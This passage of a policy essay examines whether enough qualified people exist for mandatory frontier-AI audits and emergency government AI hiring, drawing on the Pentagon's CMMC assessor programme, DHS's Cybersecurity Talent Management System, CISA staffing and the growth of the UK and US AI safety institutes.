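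Several of the plan's authors work for organisations that test AI models or could carry out audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They would benefit from more demand for auditing, though they are also among the few people who know what the work involves.

### The Pentagon's certified assessors

The US Defense Department has already tried to create a new kind of audit and the workforce to carry it out. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, set up in 2020, checks whether contractors protect sensitive government data. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently follow the existing rules, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). At Level 2, a contractor has to meet 110 security requirements. If it handles defence-related data, an accredited outside firm is supposed to assess it every three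 years.

CMMC has tiers like those Brundage and colleagues want for AI. According to ISACA, a Certified Professional can take part in a Level 2 assessment, while a Certified Assessor can conduct one and decide whether the contractor complies. ISACA runs the body that awards both certificates.

The number of assessors has grown quickly. *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), published by ISI, a company that sells compliance services, lists 314 in February 2025 and 455 in July. The Cyber AB (2026), the programme's accreditation body, reports more than 1,100 assessors and over 110 assessment firms by August 2026. The firms had certified about 2,000 contractors since early 2025.

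Those contractors are a tiny share of the companies the Pentagon planned to include. In a Business Wire press release, the security firm CyberSheath quoted a Cyber AB estimate that 118,000 companies will need Level 2 certification, described an "immediate crisis" and announced a partnership to address it. Summit 7, another vendor, replied in *There Are Enough CMMC Assessors, Contractors Just Aren't Ready* (2026) that for eight months in a row the supply of assessors had exceeded the number of contractors ready for assessment.

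Summit 7 assumes that two assessors complete two assessments a month and that a third assessor spends half their time checking the work, so every two assessments a month take 2.5 assessors. At that rate, 1,100 assessors could complete 880 assessments a month, or about 10,600 a year. Assessing 118,000 companies every three years would require about 39,300 assessments a year and roughly 4,100 assessors.

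The actual pace was much slower than either number. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports 896 final certificates in February 2026. If the total reached 2,000 by mid-August, firms were issuing about 180 a month, a fifth of what they could issue under Summit 7's assumptions. This supports Summit 7's claim that few contractors were ready, although some certified assessors may do little assessing. CyberSheath could still have been right about the future, since there were far too few assessors for all the companies that would eventually need one.

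There seems to be no official figure for waiting times. In February 2026, 110 assessments were in progress, and firms had been finishing about 90 a month since the previous July, so an assessment took a little over a month on average. That doesn't include the time a contractor waited for it to begin. A queue would probably have formed if the Pentagon had started requiring outside assessments for many more contracts in November 2026, as planned.

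GAO found in March that the Pentagon had not documented what it would do if there were too few private assessors. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO warned that frequent waivers might undermine the programme. The Pentagon agreed to develop a better plan.

Four months later, the Pentagon instead removed most of the demand. On 13 July it suspended the next phase of CMMC for a 60-day review because the cost was driving innovative companies away from defence work, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. It also ordered officials to remove outside assessments from new solicitations and existing contracts, National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) reports. The suspension was still in force on 31 August, when SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*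 (2026) appeared.

By then, more than a thousand people had qualified for work that the government might no longer require. The Cyber AB warned that the firms and assessors, who had already waited through a three-year pause, could not endure another long one. The warning is plausible, although the Cyber AB has an obvious interest in making it. AI safety researchers who spend a year on an auditing certificate would face the same risk, because a legislature can repeal an audit requirement faster than they can change careers.

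The Cyber AB also had to pass an assessment against the same 110 requirements. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside one, partly because staff who report a fault may be reporting their own poor work. This is a good argument for outside auditors. But the organisation also wrote policies and ran exercises solely to satisfy the assessors, and thought most of the documentation did little to reduce risk. It valued basic measures such as multi-factor authentication much more. An AI developer's framework is itself a document, so an Illinois audit could easily come to focus on paperwork in the same way.

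### How many frontier auditors are needed?

A simple sum gives the size of the workforce:

auditors needed = developers × audits a year × person-days per audit ÷ working days per auditor

Suppose that 12 developers each need one audit a year, that an audit takes 600 person-days (ten people for 60 working days), and that an auditor can spend 200 days a year on audits:

12 × 1 × 600 ÷ 200 = 36

These values are illustrative. The number of person-days is especially uncertain because nobody has yet done an audit under the Illinois law. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had about 18 person-days at OpenAI's offices and left large questions unanswered, but they were studying one incident. Restrictions on taking notes or copies would slow an audit.

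| Change to the example | Auditors needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 36 |
| Add three reviews a year of 100 person-days each, after major releases | 54 |
| Triple the work in each audit | 108 |
| Do every audit in the same three months, with 50 working days per auditor | 144 |

The second row matters because Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want new reviews after important changes. The situation in the last row could happen if every developer arranged its first audit for the end of 2028.

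Even 144 auditors would be only about an eighth of the number of CMMC assessors. Thirty-six auditors would be 6% of the 600 people in technical AI safety work in the 2025 count, so the field has enough people in total. But audits need experienced people, whom developers and safety institutes also want to hire, and some of these people would have conflicts of interest.

A market this small probably doesn't need a certification pipeline. An exam that cost $500,000 to develop would cost about $14,000 for each of 36 auditors. Examiners would have too few candidates to tell whether people who passed did better audits than people who failed. Most of the people qualified to write the exam would also be taking it.

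A state agency could judge 36 people more cheaply by reading their earlier reports, speaking to researchers who have worked with them and giving them a sample case. It could then designate organisations, as California plans to do, and require each one to take junior staff on real audits. This would produce new auditors slowly, but the market only needs a few each year.

A body to oversee auditors would be useful even at this size. If five firms shared the 12 developers, each would have an average of 2.4 clients, and losing one would cost a firm roughly 40% of its income. That gives auditors a strong reason not to offend their clients, which a certificate would not reduce. An overseer could compare unredacted reports from different firms, find out why a developer changed its auditor and protect a firm that lost work after an honest report.

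Six large technology companies promised to use external auditors in the White House accord of September 2026, but this may not add much demand for auditors. The accord is voluntary, and most of its signatories would presumably need an audit under Illinois law anyway. A future federal law could reduce auditors' work, because Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal audit requirement instead of its own.

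### If ordinary businesses need audits too

California's registry covers audits of any AI system and not just frontier models. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants could therefore hire a registered auditor to check that it complies with state law. If a future law made such audits compulsory, the sum would change completely. With 20,000 businesses, one audit a year and 20 person-days per audit, the answer is

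20,000 × 1 × 20 ÷ 200 = 2,000

An audit every three years would reduce this estimate to about 670, while annual audits of 100,000 businesses would raise it to 10,000. The number of businesses affects the estimate much more than the depth of each audit.

Certification makes far more sense for this market. The auditors would do similar work for many clients, such as checking that a company has listed its AI systems, that a person reviews rejected applications and that someone has calculated rejection rates for different groups. An examiner could build a fictional company with ten planted faults and count how many a candidate found. Most clients would also be unable to judge an auditor themselves, a problem that the UK's planned profession and existing AI audit certificates are meant to solve.

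Lawmakers would have to allow time for training. CMMC gained about 44 assessors a month between February 2025 and August 2026, and at that rate it would take nearly four years to train 2,000 from zero. CMMC also had a settled list of requirements to teach. A state could start with the largest businesses and add others as the number of auditors grew, but it would have to keep to its timetable, because otherwise people would be unwise to train as auditors.

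Some of these auditors would eventually apply to audit frontier developers, and a developer looking for an undemanding auditor might hire them. An official in Illinois could take a certificate in checking recruitment software as "demonstrated competence", even if the holder had never run a dangerous-capability test. The endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would be most useful here, because each certificate could list the kinds of system its holder has shown they can audit.

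## Surge hiring: the US homeland security scheme and the safety institutes

Illinois has given AI developers until 2028 to find auditors, but a government may need technical experts within weeks. The US Department of Homeland Security spent seven years building a surge hiring scheme for security specialists, and the first recruit arrived six months later.

### The Cybersecurity Talent Management System

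Congress authorised the scheme in 2014, and the department opened it in November 2021 as the Cybersecurity Talent Management System (CTMS). It let the department test applicants' skills directly, for example with work simulations, and offer pay closer to the market rate, as Government Executive's *After 7 Years, DHS's New Cyber Talent System Boasts Just One Hire* reported. In principle, a self-taught applicant could be hired over someone with a degree and several certificates.

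People who passed joined a pool from which managers could hire when they had a vacancy. The department's chief information officer, Eric Hysen, told Congress that the design was a true attempt at civil service reform, because removing one step from the hiring process or adding a pay grade would not have made the department competitive (*Testimony of Eric Hysen*, 2024). He also admitted that it had taken too long.

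The department did not know its cyber workforce well when it started. Nextgov's *DHS Needs a Better Grasp of Its Cyber Workforce, Watchdog Says* (2019) described an audit that found some 50 job titles and almost 20 occupational series for cyber staff across 12 parts of the department, so officials had to gather the data by hand. This can't have helped officials decide which jobs belonged in a new system, though nobody seems to have named it as the cause of the delay. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, had planned to hire 109 people through CTMS in 2020 and 50 in 2021, before the system existed.

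| Date | People hired through CTMS | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | 1 | The department had selected another 15 to 20 and wanted 150 selections by September |
| September 2022 | 21 | End of the first financial year |
| April 2023 | About 80 | CISA alone had hired 516 people the year before, by all routes and for all kinds of job |
| May 2024 | 189 | The department had nearly 2,000 cybersecurity vacancies |
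| Inspector general's latest count | "Several hundred" | The department had estimated 2,000 |

The middle of this record comes from Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023) and Hysen's testimony. The last row is from FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, which summarises the inspector general's report without giving an exact number.

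### Where the applicants went

In 2022, Travis Hoadley, who helped run the scheme, said that many of the department's hiring managers and personnel staff did not know enough about it. CISA's deputy director thought the biggest challenge was "convincing people how awesome it is". Hysen later said that security clearances sometimes determined how quickly people could start. The inspector general also blamed clearances, along with inconsistent hiring practices across the department and the pay gap with private companies.

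Hoadley also said that in some areas the country had only a limited number of people who could work at an expert level. This is plausible for a job like leading a search for hidden intruders, but a shortage of experts can't explain most of the hiring figures. By mid-2024, the department had received nearly 25,000 applications and had more than 1,000 people in its pool who had passed an assessment. It had made just over 345 offers. Only 189 people had started work, fewer than one in 130 applicants, even though the department had almost twice as many vacancies as people in the pool.

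Some people in the pool may not have suited the vacancies. Almost half of the early applicants wanted entry-level jobs, while the department was looking for mostly experienced people. CTMS also served only a few parts of the department at first. Still, a department with 1,000 approved candidates should find out why managers aren't hiring them before it spends more to attract applicants.

The government as a whole may also have gained fewer staff than Homeland Security hired, because some of the hires may have left vacancies at other agencies. Most of the first 2,000 applicants already worked for the federal government as employees or contractors. Kiran Ahuja, then head of the federal personnel office, said that Homeland Security's higher pay put other agencies at a disadvantage.

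Hysen's best defence of the scheme was the quality of its recruits. One set up remote penetration testing across the organisation in under nine months and cut the related costs by 70%. Another wrote a tool that unlocks files encrypted by a new kind of ransomware. A few people like this could be worth more than a hundred average recruits. But the department would have to compare them with people it hired by ordinary means to know whether CTMS was responsible for their quality.

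Hysen also reported a two-year retention rate of 94%, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. However, only 21 people had joined by September 2022, so fewer than 21 could have completed two years when he testified. The rate may cover everyone hired by then, most of whom had joined less than two years earlier. Hysen himself said the department needed more data.

A department can follow recommended workforce-planning practices without knowing whether its efforts to fix hiring and retention problems work. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce* (2025) examined five large civilian departments and found that Homeland Security had fully adopted 14 of the 15 recommended practices, more than any of the others. Yet none of the five had evaluated whether those efforts worked.

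### The AI Corps

The department moved faster when it wanted AI specialists. It announced an AI Corps of 50 people in February 2024, and by late June seven had started and another 19 were completing the entry process, according to Hysen. Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported ten hires that week, so the number seems to depend on when someone counts as hired.

More than 6,000 people had applied, or about 120 for each place. Some applicants came from leading technology companies, which suggests that government pay does not put everyone off. But the corps' main job was to help the department use AI, for instance to counter fentanyl trafficking and child sexual exploitation. Its recruits were data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers, many of whom may not have known how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

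A small team is also vulnerable to departures. The Institute for Law & AI cites a report that the leader of the corps left for U.S. Digital Response, a non-profit that helps governments with technology. An agency that depends on one person to recognise good AI researchers may lose its ability to hire more when that person leaves.

### Paying the people already there

CISA also had a retention payment, introduced in 2015, for cybersecurity staff who might otherwise leave. It spent more than $138 million on these payments from 2020 to 2024. Smalley reports in *DHS inspector general* that auditors could not trace all the money because CISA's personnel office kept no records of who had received what.

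The auditors found $1.4 million in questionable back pay to 348 employees, about $4,000 each. They also found that 240 people in jobs not directly related to cybersecurity had received payments, according to FedScoop's *DHS watchdog finds mismanagement in critical cyber talent program*. Employees without critical skills got $21,000 to $25,000 a year. Even if all 240 had received $25,000 in each of the five years, the total would be $30 million, a little over a fifth of the spending. Most of the money may therefore have gone to people in cybersecurity jobs.

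That would not make the money well spent, because a retention payment is useful only if the person has a scarce skill and would leave without it. CISA had widened eligibility without detailed procedures for checking either condition. By December 2025, the programme covered nearly half of the agency's employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Slashes Pay Incentives at Already Weakened Cyber Agency* (2025). CISA accepted all eight of the inspector general's recommendations.

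The agency told Cybersecurity Dive that it would end the payments and rely on CTMS instead, first removing staff in other jobs from the programme on 4 April 2026. ExecutiveGov's *How DHS Is Growing Skilled Cyber, UxS, C-UxS Talent* later described a revised policy that ties eligibility to occupation and performance ratings, so the agency may have narrowed the programme rather than abolished it.

A safety institute would face the same decision with even less information. If managers can't tell an evaluator with good research judgment from one who only runs tests reliably, they will have to pay both a bonus or risk losing the more valuable one.

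### Losing a third of an agency and hiring again

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025. MeriTalk's *Mullin* gives the latest reported figure in June 2026 as 2,389. Most of the losses came from layoffs, buyouts and early retirement under the Trump administration. The agency lost several times as many people as CTMS had brought into the whole department by May 2024.

The government then decided to hire again. In early June 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, announced 329 new positions and expected about 180 tentative offers that month, MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reported. In September, about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. By 25 November, the White House had said that hiring limits no longer applied to CISA,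 and the agency had added more than 200 people and expected over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*.

Even with strong political support, it took more than five months to add about 200 people. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, partly blamed the department itself. He told lawmakers that Congress grants an authority and then "we write the rules, and the rules sometimes handicap ourselves". His description could also apply to the first seven years of CTMS.

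Representative James Walkinshaw warned that recruitment would be difficult because officials had publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out. Higher pay may not persuade someone to leave a secure job for an employer that recently shed a third of its staff. AI researchers can usually find another job quickly, but they also have more attractive alternatives.

### How the two safety institutes grew

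The UK AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce led by the investor Ian Hogarth. That September, he reported that the responsible department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived in June. The taskforce quickly brought in well-known academics and worked with outside organisations, including the team that became METR, while it recruited its own staff. By early 2024 the institute had more than 20 technical researchers, and in 2025 it reported more than 100 technical staff. It advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000, combining a civil-service salary with an allowance for technical skills.

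The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had just over 20 staff in late 2025, with expertise in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is about a fifth the size of the UK institute's technical staff, although the US has far more AI researchers. CAISI also changed direction that year. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February, and the government renamed it in June, dropping the word "safety".

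Pay makes hiring harder for both institutes. Leading researchers at AI companies can earn seven or even eight figures a year, which no civil-service allowance will match. The UK institute grew anyway, so pay probably wasn't decisive for many of its recruits. Its early senior researchers may have mattered more, because they could judge applicants' work and gave applicants a reason to expect good colleagues. CTMS, by contrast, began with a new pay system that managers had to be persuaded to use.

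The US government can recruit ordinary engineers fairly quickly. The US Tech Force, run by the federal personnel office, hired nearly 500 from private companies in less than a year. CAISI could use some of them to build test environments and maintain software, but it would still need researchers to decide what to test.

### Three ways to bring in an expert

The Institute for Law & AI found three promising ways to bring in outsiders briefly during an AI crisis, but none works well for the people the government would most want.

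| Route | Advantage | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the expert's employer can share the cost | For-profit companies, including the leading AI developers, are excluded |
| Expert or consultant appointment | The agency can recruit from private companies | The expert may not do work that regular employees already do |
| Schedule A appointment, an exception to ordinary competitive hiring | The expert can do a wider range of work | The employer and agency cannot share the cost |

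The limit on consultants is especially awkward in a surge. If CAISI needed ten more people for a month to run the tests its staff already run, the rule could prevent consultants from helping, even though those tests are probably the easiest work to hand to a newcomer. Under the rule, consultants could more easily help with unusual questions, but newcomers most need experience for that work.

All three routes routinely take three to six months. If an agency had started hiring on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed its breach, an expert would have arrived in mid-October at the earliest, seven weeks after METR and Redwood Research published their investigation.

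Security clearances can take even longer. Applicants usually wait several months for a Secret clearance and six months to more than a year for access to the most sensitive intelligence. If an agency took three months to hire someone and only then began a six-month clearance, the whole process would take nine months. The institute therefore recommends running checks at the same time and using more interim clearances.

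Only US citizens can get these clearances, which excludes many researchers at American AI companies and universities. Past drug use may disqualify others or discourage them from applying. An agency could reduce the problem by separating classified information from the rest of the work. For example, a foreign researcher could study an AI agent's transcripts while a cleared colleague compared the findings with intelligence reports.

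Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid. Many AI researchers own shares or options in their employers, and they are unlikely to sell them for a few weeks of government service. Restrictions on their later work could last much longer than the job. The person who knows a model best usually works for its developer, whose conduct the government may be investigating. In that case, an agency should probably question the developer's staff as witnesses and appoint someone else to judge their answers.

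Employers have their own reasons to refuse. A company whose model has just caused an incident needs its safety researchers more than usual, and so do competitors that might have the same problem. Agencies may also compete for the same few people if none knows whom the others have approached.

### A reserve for AI emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI proposes a national reserve corps to do most of this work before a crisis. The government would select and clear experts from companies, universities and non-profits, train them together and call them up for short periods. Members would receive pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The corps could belong to the White House, the Department of Energy, Homeland Security or NIST. The institute thinks only this one of its six recommendations might come close to meeting the need by itself.

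The corps would have to be much larger than the team it could send. Suppose a reserve has 60 people when an incident occurs at a large developer. If 20 of them have a financial interest in that developer or its competitors, 40 remain. If employers release only half of those, the government gets 20, or two or three people for each of the institute's eight categories of expertise if they are spread evenly. A reserve of this size could still work, but officials would need to recruit for the skills most likely to be unavailable in a crisis.

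Estonia shows that such a reserve can work for ordinary cybersecurity. It created a volunteer Cyber Defence Unit after large cyberattacks in 2007 disrupted its government, banks and media. The unit is part of the Estonian Defence League, a national volunteer organisation. Its members keep their ordinary jobs and train together for emergencies. They include IT specialists from important public services and companies, as well as lawyers and economists.

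Estonia's use of cyber volunteers is easier to organise than an AI reserve would be, for two reasons. Banks, telephone companies and ministries use much of the same technology, so a volunteer's daily work is good preparation for defending another organisation. An AI reservist might have to investigate a model that only its developer has used and whose tools and training methods are unfamiliar. Estonian volunteers also usually share the goals of the organisation they are helping, whereas an AI developer could have a reason to hide how an incident happened.

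The US could avoid some of these problems by arranging contracts in advance. The institute suggests paying experts a retainer so they can start as soon as an agency needs them, and adding crisis clauses to contracts with organisations that already work for the government. It thinks federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest near-term source of help, because they know how government works and employ many people who already have clearances. They don't have enough specialists for every kind of crisis, but an agency could call on the ones they have within days.

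### When faster hiring helps

The usual lesson from CTMS is that faster hiring rules help only if enough qualified people exist and someone can recognise them. *Hackers Wanted* (2014), a RAND study by Martin Libicki, David Senty and Julia Pollak, used labour-market research and interviews with managers and educators to examine the supply of such people. It concluded that the shortage was mainly at the top, among people who could detect a well-hidden intruder or find a weakness nobody knew about. Their skills required unusual aptitude and long practice, and some could earn more than $200,000 a year.

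More courses and higher pay were already drawing ordinary practitioners into security. Libicki and colleagues warned that drastic measures to train more would take five to ten years to produce results, by which time demand might have changed. Large employers were also meeting some of their needs by training and promoting existing staff. For the government, they recommended waiving civil-service rules that impeded hiring and improving tests for identifying promising candidates, both of which CTMS eventually tried to do.

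The homeland security scheme progressed slowly even though the department could set its own pay and its assessments identified more than 1,000 suitable people. Too few managers wanted to use the scheme, and the department had no quick way to clear the people they chose. The usual lesson therefore leaves out the work between identifying a good candidate and having them start the job.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement, another part of the same department, doubled its officers and agents to 22,000 in less than a year. The inspector general praised it for concentrating on people with law-enforcement experience who had already passed background checks. There are many such people, and employers can easily identify them from their work history. The department could thus hire quickly when candidates were easy to find and partly vetted, though the size of the increase is little guide to the recruits'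 quality.

For routine tasks in AI testing, the nearest equivalent would be security engineers with clearances. A safety institute could use a planted-fault test to find out within a day which of them could do the work. There would be enough of these engineers for a modest surge, since the institutes employ only dozens or hundreds of people.

A government hiring for research judgment may have plenty of applicants and still not know whom to choose. The Institute for Law & AI found that federal hiring often favours traditional credentials. Some independent researchers with only a bachelor's degree have made useful contributions to AI security, but a standard credential filter would reject them before anyone read their work. An agency without good researchers of its own should borrow one or two to choose its first recruits, even if the paperwork is slow.
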